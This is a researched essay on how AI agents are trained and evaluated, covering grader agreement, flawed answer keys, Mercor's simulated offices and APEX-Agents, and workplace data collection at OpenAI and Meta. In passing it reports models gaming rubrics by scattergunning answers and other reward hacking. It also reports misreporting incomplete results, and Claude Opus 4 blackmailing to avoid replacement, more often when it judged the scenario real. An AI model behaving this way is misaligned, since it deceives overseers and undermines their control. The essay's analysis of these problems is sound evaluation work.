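where M is the model's time, R the review, H the human's time for the whole job and w the model's win rate. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Checking uses up most of what the model saves, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer's verdict is right.

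OpenAI now has a second, internal version of GDPval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists it among the tests in OpenAI's November 2026 charts for GPT-6.2 and notes that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models score similarly in most of those charts. Mowshowitz also thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. This is a reviewer's impression rather than an experimental result, but it is what one would expect of a model trained heavily against machine graders.

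The same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, the same bias Patwardhan and colleagues suspected in their grader a year earlier.

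### What disagreement does to training

Suppose two of the former bankers compare pairs of credit memos and agree 70% of the time, about the GDPval level. One possible explanation is carelessness. Each pair contains a better memo, and each banker sometimes picks the wrong one because it is late or the file is long. If each banker is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

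p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

This gives p ≈ 0.82. A model that always picked the better memo would therefore agree with each banker 82% of the time, more often than the bankers agree with each other. So a model can exceed 70% agreement without learning any banker's quirks, but it can exceed 82% only by predicting the banker's mistakes.

Careless errors do limited damage. When ratings serve as the reward, 18% of them favor the worse memo, but the other 82% outweigh them. On average, the reward still favors the better memo, at a little under two-thirds of the strength it would have without errors. If three such bankers vote on each pair, the majority is right 91% of the time.

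None of this works if the bankers really disagree about lending. One may care most about whether the borrower's cash flow covers the repayments, and the other about what the bank could seize if it didn't. Both have read the files carefully and would give the same verdicts next month. A third banker's vote would then show only which view that banker shares. Even if a model learned to match the first banker's ratings perfectly, it would match the second's only 70% of the time. On the disputed 30%, it would have learned only one person's preferences. If the developer trains the model on equal numbers of ratings from each banker, their effects on the disputed pairs roughly cancel out, but if one banker rated more memos, the model will favor that banker's preferences.

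A bank that wants memos to suit its own credit committee may be happy with this. But when a developer sells one model to every bank, the taste of a few contractors spreads to all the banks without anyone having chosen it.

The developer can tell the explanations apart in two fairly cheap ways. It can show a banker the same pair again a month later, since a careless verdict will often change and a considered one usually won't. It can also check how well the model agrees with a second banker, whose ratings weren't used in training. If agreement with the first banker keeps rising while agreement with the second stays flat, the model is learning the first banker's preferences rather than learning about lending. Both checks assume that the verdicts are the bankers' own, which is not true of contractors who secretly get theirs from an AI model.

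### When the answer key is wrong

Graders who use the same answer key will agree with one another even when its writer has made a mistake. They will all mark the correct answer wrong, and a model trained on their grades will be penalised each time it gets the question right.

In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. The research nonprofit FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted many of the official answers.

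The exam's makers probably made this worse by keeping questions that the leading models of the time had failed, because a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer half of the other 95 correctly. Removing the questions they got right leaves 47.5 sound questions and 5 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to nearly 10%. If the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, only 19 of those remain, and the share is 21%. Data vendors that pay experts to write tasks that the best models fail face the same problem, and it gets worse as the models improve.

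The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis now uses this set for its main index of model ability and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

Programming tests have such errors too, even though a computer does the marking. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark in which some tasks were impossible. Expert review removed some of the faults, but nearly 18 months later *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that flawed tests remained. Some rejected correct fixes because the code differed from what the test's author expected, and others demanded things the task never mentioned. Models had also seen some of the material in training, so OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark.

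### Judging research proposals

There is no answer key for which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure whether AI models can judge this in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

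Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Graders in GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time, but they were comparing finished work, while the researchers had to guess how experiments would turn out.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. Some 17% of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% from confusing text, 5% from doubt about how well the proposal answered the question, and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. These causes total 37%, and more care or clearer instructions could in principle remove most of them. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These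 last two groups, 44% in total, are real differences of professional opinion. The remaining 19% had other causes.

Baig and colleagues' main finding about method is that agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed their verdicts and only those held with strong confidence were counted. Each verdict was compared with those of the two researchers who had not been part of the same conversation. Across all verdicts, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose only among the strongly confident verdicts, from 59% to 68%, and these made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Discussion seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid, but not to agree more in general.

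For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident verdicts in which the two scores were at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The filter is reasonable for building a test, but the 77% applies only to the pairs that passed it, not to proposals in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. With a day for each, they would presumably have misread less, though they might well still have disagreed about what matters.

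The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so 41% of the time. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

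Giving the models examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations showed that they often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques that a particular researcher tends to like. They were learning the habits of individual raters, as the model in the bankers' example would.

Baig and colleagues think future models could match people, and point out that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But with 92 pairs in all, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Luck could explain every other model's score, and Fable 5's overall score of 60% is only just outside the range that luck could explain. A developer that wants to reward a model for good research judgement would still have to rely on people's verdicts, and if it followed Baig and colleagues' method, it would discard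 most of the verdicts it paid for.

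## Mercor's simulated workplaces

The data vendor Mercor pays professionals to create simulated offices where AI agents can practise the work of a banker or a consultant. Agents learning these jobs need somewhere to practise as well as someone to grade them, and a real office is a bad place for this because an agent in training gets many of its attempts wrong.

### Inventing a mining company

Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. It describes a kind of project that Mercor calls world-building. Mercor gathers a team of bankers, lawyers or consultants, gives them email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and tells them to role-play a team in their own profession. Together they write the hundred or more documents that a real project would produce, such as slide decks, meeting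 notes and financial forecasts. One project concerned a fictional mining company considering whether to enter the data-centre business.

*APEX-Agents*, a paper by Mercor's researchers (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), describes teams that spent five to ten days on a project, with members playing a partner, an analyst or an associate and one expert playing the customer. In one scenario, consultants from the invented firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners help a company called PureLife Wellness decide which countries to expand into. The team does the project from scratch, so the files include drafts and messages as well as the finished work. People working together for a week leave some facts in an email and others in the third tab of a spreadsheet, while a single author creating the files would probably put each fact where a reader expects it.

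A second team then receives the documents and writes tasks. For the mining company, a task might be to calculate how many years a data centre would take to pay for itself. This could require the expected revenue from the forecast, the agreed construction cost from the meeting notes, and the electricity price from a late email that replaces the one in the slides. The expert tries the task on current models and, if they solve it, makes it harder until they fail. The expert then writes a rubric and a "gold output", the ideal answer.

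Workers call such tasks stumpers, and one told Dzieza that writing them sounds easy but is really hard. Models fail at unexpected tasks. A model may answer advanced physics questions but tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that don't connect.

The rubric for the payback task might have three criteria: the answer uses the new electricity price, uses the agreed construction cost, and gives the correct number of years. Mercor's published rubrics are similarly short, averaging four criteria, compared with 19 in Surge's typical instruction-following task. Each criterion covers something the answer must contain, so an agent can earn few easy points without the right answer.

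Choosing tasks because a model fails them also selects for faulty tasks, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. To check for this, Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not seen the tasks before to do 96 of them from scratch. About one in ten had a minor problem in its request, rubric or description. Mercor fixed these problems and looked for similar ones in the other tasks. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, so one person would need about 34 working weeks to check 1,000 tasks this way.

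### Working copies of office software

In July 2026 Mercor announced that it would buy Deeptune, a New York company that builds copies of the software office staff use. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), divides a training environment into the software, the tasks and the "verifiers" that determine whether the agent succeeded. Mercor's experts already wrote the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of applications, from spreadsheets to the customer-records system Salesforce.

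Deeptune's chief executive, Tim Lupo, calls these copies "training gyms" and has compared them to a flight simulator, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and Foody had invested his own money in the company. He told Fortune (2026) that the prospect of buying it was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing.

In Surge's CoreCraft experiment, described in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran every attempt at a task in its own copy of the simulated company. Training needs these copies because if the attempts shared one set of records, an agent that processed a return in the first attempt would change the task for the second. Comparing their scores would then give the training software very little information. Separate copies also let an agent issue a wrong refund without costing anyone money.

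CoreCraft sells computer parts online. The agent has 23 tools for searching or changing more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties, stock and promotions. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), Surge's earlier paper on CoreCraft, explains that Surge chose customer support partly because deploying agents there would take little effort. Mercor's worlds consist mainly of documents for the agent to read, whereas CoreCraft is mostly a database for it to query and update.

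Mercor's experts carry out a project first and then look for tasks in the material it produced, whereas Surge starts with tasks and creates every record and tool to support one. Surge's approach is more efficient, but it could teach an agent to assume that everything it finds is there for a reason, which is not true of most shared drives. Surge partly offsets this by deliberately adding flaws such as incomplete records and contradictory timestamps.

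Some of the most useful complications for training agents come from the software. In one CoreCraft task, GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results, and it returned ten, the earliest from 18 November. GPT-5.2 reported these as the complete list, even though it had set the limit itself. An employee who had used the program for a week would have asked for the next page. An agent can learn to do the same only if the simulated software has the same limit as the real program.

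Surge's grader model evaluates the agent's final response, while Mercor's also receives a log of what the agent changed. If an agent says it issued a refund but didn't, the log makes the false claim much easier to catch.

### Scores on APEX-Agents

Mercor made the public benchmark APEX-Agents from worlds of this kind. The January 2026 version has 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each, and 480 tasks split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor drew on 256 experts, including former staff of McKinsey and Morgan Stanley. The agent receives one message and can take up to 250 steps, using email, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and other programs. In one short task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price implied by one file and the earnings in another.

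An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Its score is the share of tasks it passes in a single attempt, averaged over eight attempts per task. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for repeated attempts are more relevant to training. In eight tries at each task, Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks every time and 23.3% only some of the time, and it never passed the other 63.3%. If it had had a 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once, rather than 36.7%, and almost none every time. So its chances differed greatly from task to task.

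With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight attempts, the agent could have learned only from that 23%. Vidgen and colleagues recommend partial credit for training, but 92 of the 480 tasks have a single criterion, so partial credit on those tasks is the same as pass-or-fail.

Scores have since risen very fast:

| | January 2026 | September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
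| Tasks passed in one attempt | 24.0% | 68.6% | 84.2% |

The November figures come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which puts Gemini 4 Argon second at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 third at 80.1%. The order of the top three is uncertain because the margins of error are more than four points each way.

The scores in the table aren't directly comparable. In September, Mercor replaced the benchmark with a version that has 31 worlds and 240 tasks, and Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Scores also depend on the settings. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports results on the earlier version at the models' default reasoning effort, and says they aren't comparable with Mercor's because the leaderboard uses maximum effort and newer software. Still, the improvement is so large that clearer wording probably doesn't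 explain most of it.

Mercor revised the benchmark because models had been cheating by giving several answers when the files pointed to one, which Bennett and colleagues call scattergunning. The old criteria checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so an agent that was unsure whether to use the mean or the median could report both results and pass, whereas a banker would normally choose one. If a task involved two such choices, the agent could cover every combination by reporting four figures.

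The new grader model gives such answers no credit, and the agents' instructions state this. Some older models still lost more than 20% under the new grader, while newer ones generally lost nothing. The stricter grader also wrongly rejects 8.0% of the criteria that an answer meets, up from 5.3%.

Some models hedged because the task was unclear. Domain experts therefore audited the tasks three times, and Mercor put the missing details into the worlds' emails, spreadsheets and other documents, where the agents had to look for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Both did significantly better on tasks when they looked. Checking how colleagues usually do a calculation before starting it is an office skill that the January version tested less well.

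Mercor's scores are harder to interpret because it has also sold training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks. Dzieza's workers saw references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests that there are many more worlds than the public ones. Mercor forbids training on the new benchmark, but a leading model may well have practised in other worlds that Mercor built in the same way. That would be legitimate, but a high score would then partly reflect familiarity with Mercor's style. The best model scores 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks on Mercor's own page that grades finished memos and contract edits. The scoring is different, so the gap has no exact meaning, but it is a reason not to take 84% as the share of a lawyer's work that an agent can do.

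### What buyers pay and what worries them

Most of this market is private. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, got answers from 18 people at companies that sell environments and at AI developers that use them. Many of the sellers have an interest in describing the market as booming, but buyers confirmed some of the prices.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
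| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a developer | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Slack figure from a single interviewee. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is small compared with computing costs. OpenAI's computing for research and development was projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026.

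Computing costs also explain why a cheap task can be a bad purchase. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in this market, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Suppose that 40% of tasks costing $200 are faulty, but only 5% of those costing $1,000. With computing included, each sound task then costs about $4,300 at the lower price and $3,600 at the higher one. These figures leave out the harm from faulty tasks, which may teach the model something wrong.

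When interviewees described quality, they most often mentioned resistance to reward hacking. One researcher called it the minimum. In programming tasks, models have looked up solutions online or found the repaired code in a later version of the same project. The scattershot answers on APEX-Agents are an office equivalent. They would do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because the model would learn to hedge. Founders told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

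Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees named a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model passes 2% of the time has a 28% chance of producing at least one success in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. If every attempt fails, the buyer can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible until another expert solves it without seeing the answer. One person suggested including some tasks that the model never passes, since they may become learnable later, and dropping tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time.

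One founder said that the main difficulty was managing experts and controlling quality, rather than finding the experts. Another said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited the company's revenue. The work doesn't get easier with volume, because each task is different and only someone from the relevant profession can tell whether it is sound. Large vendors such as Mercor and Surge can charge for having reviewers and procedures in place, as well as for supplying people quickly.

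A researcher at an AI developer asked how anyone could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs", meaning AI language models. Dzieza found one who was using them, a retail expert writing tasks about inventory dashboards that were meant to stump a model. The time allowed for each task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to phrase the request so that they couldn't answer it, then had another chatbot make the result sound less artificial. Her tasks may still have stumped the model, but the buyer was paying for a retail expert's knowledge of stock control, and a chatbot's suggestions are a poor substitute for that.

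Sellers often don't know how buyers use their environments. Most requests are for reinforcement learning, but some developers train their models to imitate successful attempts instead. One founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers split their use between the two.

### How much a fictional office can teach

Foody argues that models lack experience and can gain it only by practising where the work takes place. The best public evidence that a fictional office can provide some of this experience comes from CoreCraft. After training in CoreCraft, Surge's model did better on new CoreCraft tasks and rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on an outside test of retail customer service. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are much less similar, it solved 19 of 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

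Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. The experiment can't separate these factors, because they did not train a second model in a cruder version of CoreCraft, a comparison they leave to future work. A less realistic simulated company with equally varied tasks might have worked just as well. The outside tests are also simulations, so the gains show that practice in one artificial setting helps in others, but not whether it helps as much in a real office.

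Some training environments are also very unrealistic. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a common product is a buggy imitation of a website, built quickly with AI and useless for training.

Mercor's worlds are much better than that, but they leave out a good deal of office life. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that communications and meetings took up 28% of their working time. Agents in the January benchmark had no web search and no one to talk to, and were told that they "cannot ask for help or further clarification". The simulated world contained every file needed for a task, whereas real files often lack the number that matters, and a good analyst then calls someone. Since September, every task has also had one correct answer.

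The rubrics also favour questions with settled answers. Of the 160 consulting tasks in the January version, 35 involved testing how results change under different assumptions, 31 involved analysing surveys or interviews, and only 5 required a strategic recommendation. The mining company's project was about whether to enter the data-centre business. A second team can check a payback period against the spreadsheet, but it can't check whether the investment would have been wise, because the role-play ends before the outcome is known.

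A model may also behave differently if it can tell that the office is fictional. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at an invented company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced. It resorted to blackmail far more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. Because the experiment was about misconduct, it gives little reason to think that an agent would add up a forecast differently in a real company, but it is more relevant to habits such as caution and honesty. No APEX-Agents task called for deleting files, and in January agents did so in only 36 of 30,720 runs. This is reassuring unless they were more careful because they suspected a test.

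The models have plenty of clues that they are being tested. They get a single message from a consultancy with an invented name, no colleague ever replies, and the September instructions include a warning that scattergunning several answers will earn a zero. The newer models mostly gave single answers under those conditions. Mercor hasn't shown that they would do the same for a real client who gave no warning about grades.

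Even a perfect simulated workplace would teach an AI agent only part of a job. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, Foody (2026) wrote that professional work depends on knowing both how a task is done and how a particular company does it. Former bankers can build their general knowledge of the work into an invented bank, but knowledge of how a particular bank operates has to come from that bank's staff and files.

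## Training agents on employees' work and company records

Real files show how a particular company does a task and what it accepts as finished. When deciding whether a borrower can afford a loan, one bank might exclude one-off income, such as money from the sale of a warehouse, while another counts half of it. Former bankers who invent a bank have to pick one rule, and an agent could learn that rule perfectly and still write memos that a real credit committee sends back. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Adarsh Hiremath, who runs Mercor with Foody, made the same point about public benchmarks, saying a model can score well on them and still mishandle the "systems, policies and edge cases" peculiar to one company.

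An AI developer can get this knowledge by asking people for files from their past jobs. An employer can also record its own staff, or have its specialists write tests for its agents and correct the agents' work.

### Files from previous jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported, based on internal documents, that OpenAI and the data vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work they had "actually done" in current or past jobs (summarised in Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*). Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the document, spreadsheet, slide deck or code that the contractor had produced in response. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors could also make up an example if it was realistic.

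According to OpenAI's document, the purpose is to measure how well models perform such tasks, as GDPval does. Outlook Business describes the files as training material too. The format would suit both uses, because the request can serve as a task and the finished file can serve as an example to imitate or as the starting point for a rubric.

OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and "material nonpublic information", such as internal strategy or unreleased product details. It also pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called Superstar Scrubbing for advice on what to delete.

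Following these instructions for a credit memo would be difficult. Deleting the borrower's name does little to hide its identity if the memo describes the only ferry operator in a small port. Deleting the industry, the place and the figures would protect the borrower but leave almost nothing to learn about lending. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026), a paper on what firms keep of their employees' know-how, describes this trade-off, in which redaction may either destroy the lesson or preserve it and leak the context. The memo also contains the bank's own secrets, including its pricing and the covenants it insists on. A banker who used them every day might not think of them as secret, and they are much of what makes a real memo more useful than an invented one.

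Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk" by trusting contractors to decide what was confidential. Brown doubted that AI developers take the time to check for trade secrets that slip through. Contractors are at risk too, because sharing even a file with the confidential details removed can break a non-disclosure agreement with a former employer, which may own the work. WIRED could not establish what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake used.

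According to Abdullahi, OpenAI also considered buying data from businesses that had shut down, but dropped the idea over concerns about fully removing personal information. A contractor can remove such information from one familiar spreadsheet more easily than a developer can from a defunct company's entire archive. Still, it is odd to rely on thousands of individual judgements about what to remove when OpenAI was not confident it could do this itself for a whole company's records.

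### Recording staff at Meta

In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a memo seen by Reuters. The software ran on a list of approved apps and websites. Meta said agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks needed real examples of how people do them, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would use the data for no other purpose.

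Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Bosworth expects agents to take over most tasks, leaving employees to "direct, review and help them improve".

Recordings work well for teaching an agent to operate a menu, but they contain much less about judgement. If a credit officer opens a borrower's tax return, waits two minutes and deletes a paragraph from the memo, the recording includes the deletion but not the reason for it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) makes the general point that many different accounts of how a professional thinks will fit the same observed behaviour.

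Employees asked Bosworth how Meta would protect their health and financial data, since the tool could monitor Gmail. Bosworth suggested that they not check personal email at work and told another employee that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". Contractors who label data have long worked under similar surveillance, but it was new to Meta's own staff. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Some employees feared that the recordings would help build their replacements.

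Some staff ignored the consent prompt or disabled the software in their device settings, and others handed out flyers, according to heise online's *After protests*. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition. Meta made concessions that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and request a full exemption, though The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the company did not give the criteria for one.

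Meta had also said only a few engineers could see the raw data. On 22 June it suspended the programme because sensitive data had been accessible to the whole company. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. An employee quoted in TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) agreed, but was "incensed" that Meta had not secured the data as promised.

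By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether collecting them was worthwhile.

The protests would have affected the data as well as morale. Employees who pause the recorder for sensitive tasks remove those tasks from the training set, and the people who disable it are unlikely to be a random sample. Making participation optional would be fairer but would leave larger gaps in the data. Voluntary participation also might not satisfy European law. Meta recorded only US-based staff, and The Next Web notes that an employee's consent is considered doubtful under the European Union's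 data protection rules because the employer has so much more power.

### Tests for one company's agent

An employer can learn more about judgement by asking its specialists directly. In November 2026 Foody described how Mercor builds evaluations for individual companies from their workflows. Mercor does this with "enterprises and experts in their fields", a phrase that doesn't specify how much the customer's staff write and how much Mercor's contractors write. At the bank, the credit officers would have to supply at least the criteria that depend on bank policy, since no outsider knows them.

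A bank might start by testing models on 50 old loan applications. Its officers could write a rubric that requires the model to exclude one-off income from each memo, use the bank's standard covenants and send any loan above a certain size to a second approver. Even a model that understands lending very well would fail the last requirement if nobody had told it the limit. The results would show which models meet the bank's standard and where training might help. Mercor proposes that companies then post-train a capable open model on their own work, partly in the copies of office software that Deeptune makes. The bank would need to keep some of the 50 applications out of training so that it could still test how the agent handles a new borrower.

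A company's past decisions also reflect its bad habits. If the bank has been too generous to longstanding customers, a test based on its committee's past approvals will reward an agent for being equally generous. The bank's own officers know its policies better than outside experts do, but outside experts don't share its habits, so the bank might pay a few of them to review the rubric.

Foody's announcement includes no results from a customer. Foody does say, of working with both AI developers and other companies, that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". This may mean only that Mercor improves its methods. But the developers sell their models to the bank's competitors, so the bank should find out what Mercor may reuse before letting it see the loan files.

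### A record of every correction

Experts write tests occasionally, but a credit officer who reviews an agent's drafts corrects its mistakes every day. In the McKinsey example, those corrections might never reach the model. Weber and Taneja, at the company Pheo, designed a system called ADAPT to keep and use such corrections. It sits between a company's own software and the AI models it uses.

For each request, ADAPT has a model write several drafts using different settings or instructions. A scorer, such as a grader model, rates them on six qualities that the professional helped to define, including fit with the professional's method, use of approved sources and a clear next step. The professional sees the highest-scoring draft and accepts or corrects it. ADAPT then stores the result as a preference record with four parts:

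(x, y⁺, y⁻, w)

Here x is the request, y⁺ the better version, y⁻ the worse version and w the weight of the comparison. For example, if the agent counts the sale of a warehouse as regular income and the officer removes it, the officer's version becomes y⁺, the agent's becomes y⁻, and w is 1. ADAPT also stores comparisons between the top-scoring draft and each draft it rejected. No human makes these comparisons, so they get a weight of 0.2 to 0.5. Weber and Taneja used 0.35 in their pilot.

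Even at a weight of 0.35 each, the three automatic records from a request with four drafts total 1.05, compared with 1 for the officer's decision. If training counts records in proportion to their weights, the scorer's preferences will influence the agent about as much as the officer's.

The records stay within the company's environment. When a new request arrives, the company can steer the agent by retrieving relevant corrections and adding them to the model's instructions. This takes effect within hours and leaves the model unchanged, so the company can undo a correction by removing its record. The company can also retrain the model once it has enough records, though Weber and Taneja do not say how many that is. One method is direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response y⁺ more likely relative to the rejected response y⁻ without training a separate reward model. ADAPT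 rejects an update that lowers the quality scores. Deleting a record after retraining would not remove its effect on the model.

The corrections also determine how much the agent may do alone. It starts by observing, then writes drafts that a professional must review or approve before they have any effect, and may eventually work independently while the professional handles exceptions. ADAPT tracks each skill separately, using the share of outputs that needed correction:

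ρ = corrected outputs / all outputs

For most promotions, ρ must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three groups of outputs earlier. If the company has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if quality drops.

A falling correction rate may mean that the agent is learning, or that the officer checking its memos has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recognise the second possibility and recommend planting known errors from time to time. Suppose an officer corrects 20 of the first 50 memos, then 14, 9 and 4 of the next three groups of 50, so the rate falls from 40% to 8%. If the officer now catches only one planted error in five, the 4 corrections imply about 20 faulty memos, as many as the officer corrected in the first group.

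The evidence for ADAPT is thin so far. The pilot used 40 to 60 requests per condition, with one AI model writing the answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the writing model could only search a professional's published material, and 0.957 after that material had been turned into descriptions of the professional's method and style. Two of the six qualities scored were how closely the answers matched that method and style, so some of the improvement was almost guaranteed. On unfamiliar topics the average fell to 0.930, and combining several drafts restored it. All these scores came before any human review. Storing corrections is a sensible idea, but the pilot did not compare an agent with stored corrections to one without them.

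### Who owns what an employee has learned

Weber and Taneja say the organisation owns the preference records. This protects the bank from its AI supplier, but they don't consider any claim by the officer who made the corrections. They discuss consent mainly in relation to people whose conversations the agent observes, such as clients in a coaching session.

The bank has a good claim to the loan officer's expertise. The officer learned to judge loans on the bank's time, with its customers and colleagues, and on loans whose losses the bank paid for. Correcting drafts is also part of the job. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* accepts much of this, arguing that firms and workers produce expertise together and that "no simple claim of individual ownership survives". The same reasoning weakens the bank's claim to all of the officer's expertise, since an experienced officer will have learned a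 good deal at other banks.

The worker's case is that judgement used to leave with the worker, in memory and personal notes, so a bank had to keep paying the worker to keep using it. Now the bank can keep a working version of that judgement in an agent. The worker can still take the same skill elsewhere, but it will be worth less if other banks have agents that can do the work. Suppliers may speed up this loss of value. Platformer reported in April 2026 that the law firm Freshfields had agreed with Anthropic to build legal tools that can later be sold to rival firms. Whether the lawyers whose work goes into such tools get a share of the proceeds will depend on their agreements with the firm.

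*Expertise capture in workplace AI* suggests creating a store of expertise that workers control, either alone or jointly with their employer. A bank officer, for example, could have a say in whether the bank retrains an agent on the officer's old corrections after the officer leaves, or could be paid if it does. Without an agreement, the employer usually decides by default because it controls the systems that hold the records.

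Contracts and trade-secret law settle the simpler cases. Employment contracts usually give the employer ownership of the documents that staff produce, and non-disclosure agreements restrict what staff may share. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It generally does not let an employer claim an employee's general skill. A bank officer who changes employers can therefore still use their skill at spotting inflated sales figures, but can't take the old bank's pricing model.

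Stored corrections blur the line between personal know-how and company information. "Leave out one-off income" is ordinary professional knowledge, but in ADAPT it is also an entry in the bank's private database. The law firm DLA Piper expects more litigation over where that line falls, and thinks AI will create new categories of trade secret that depend on a model.

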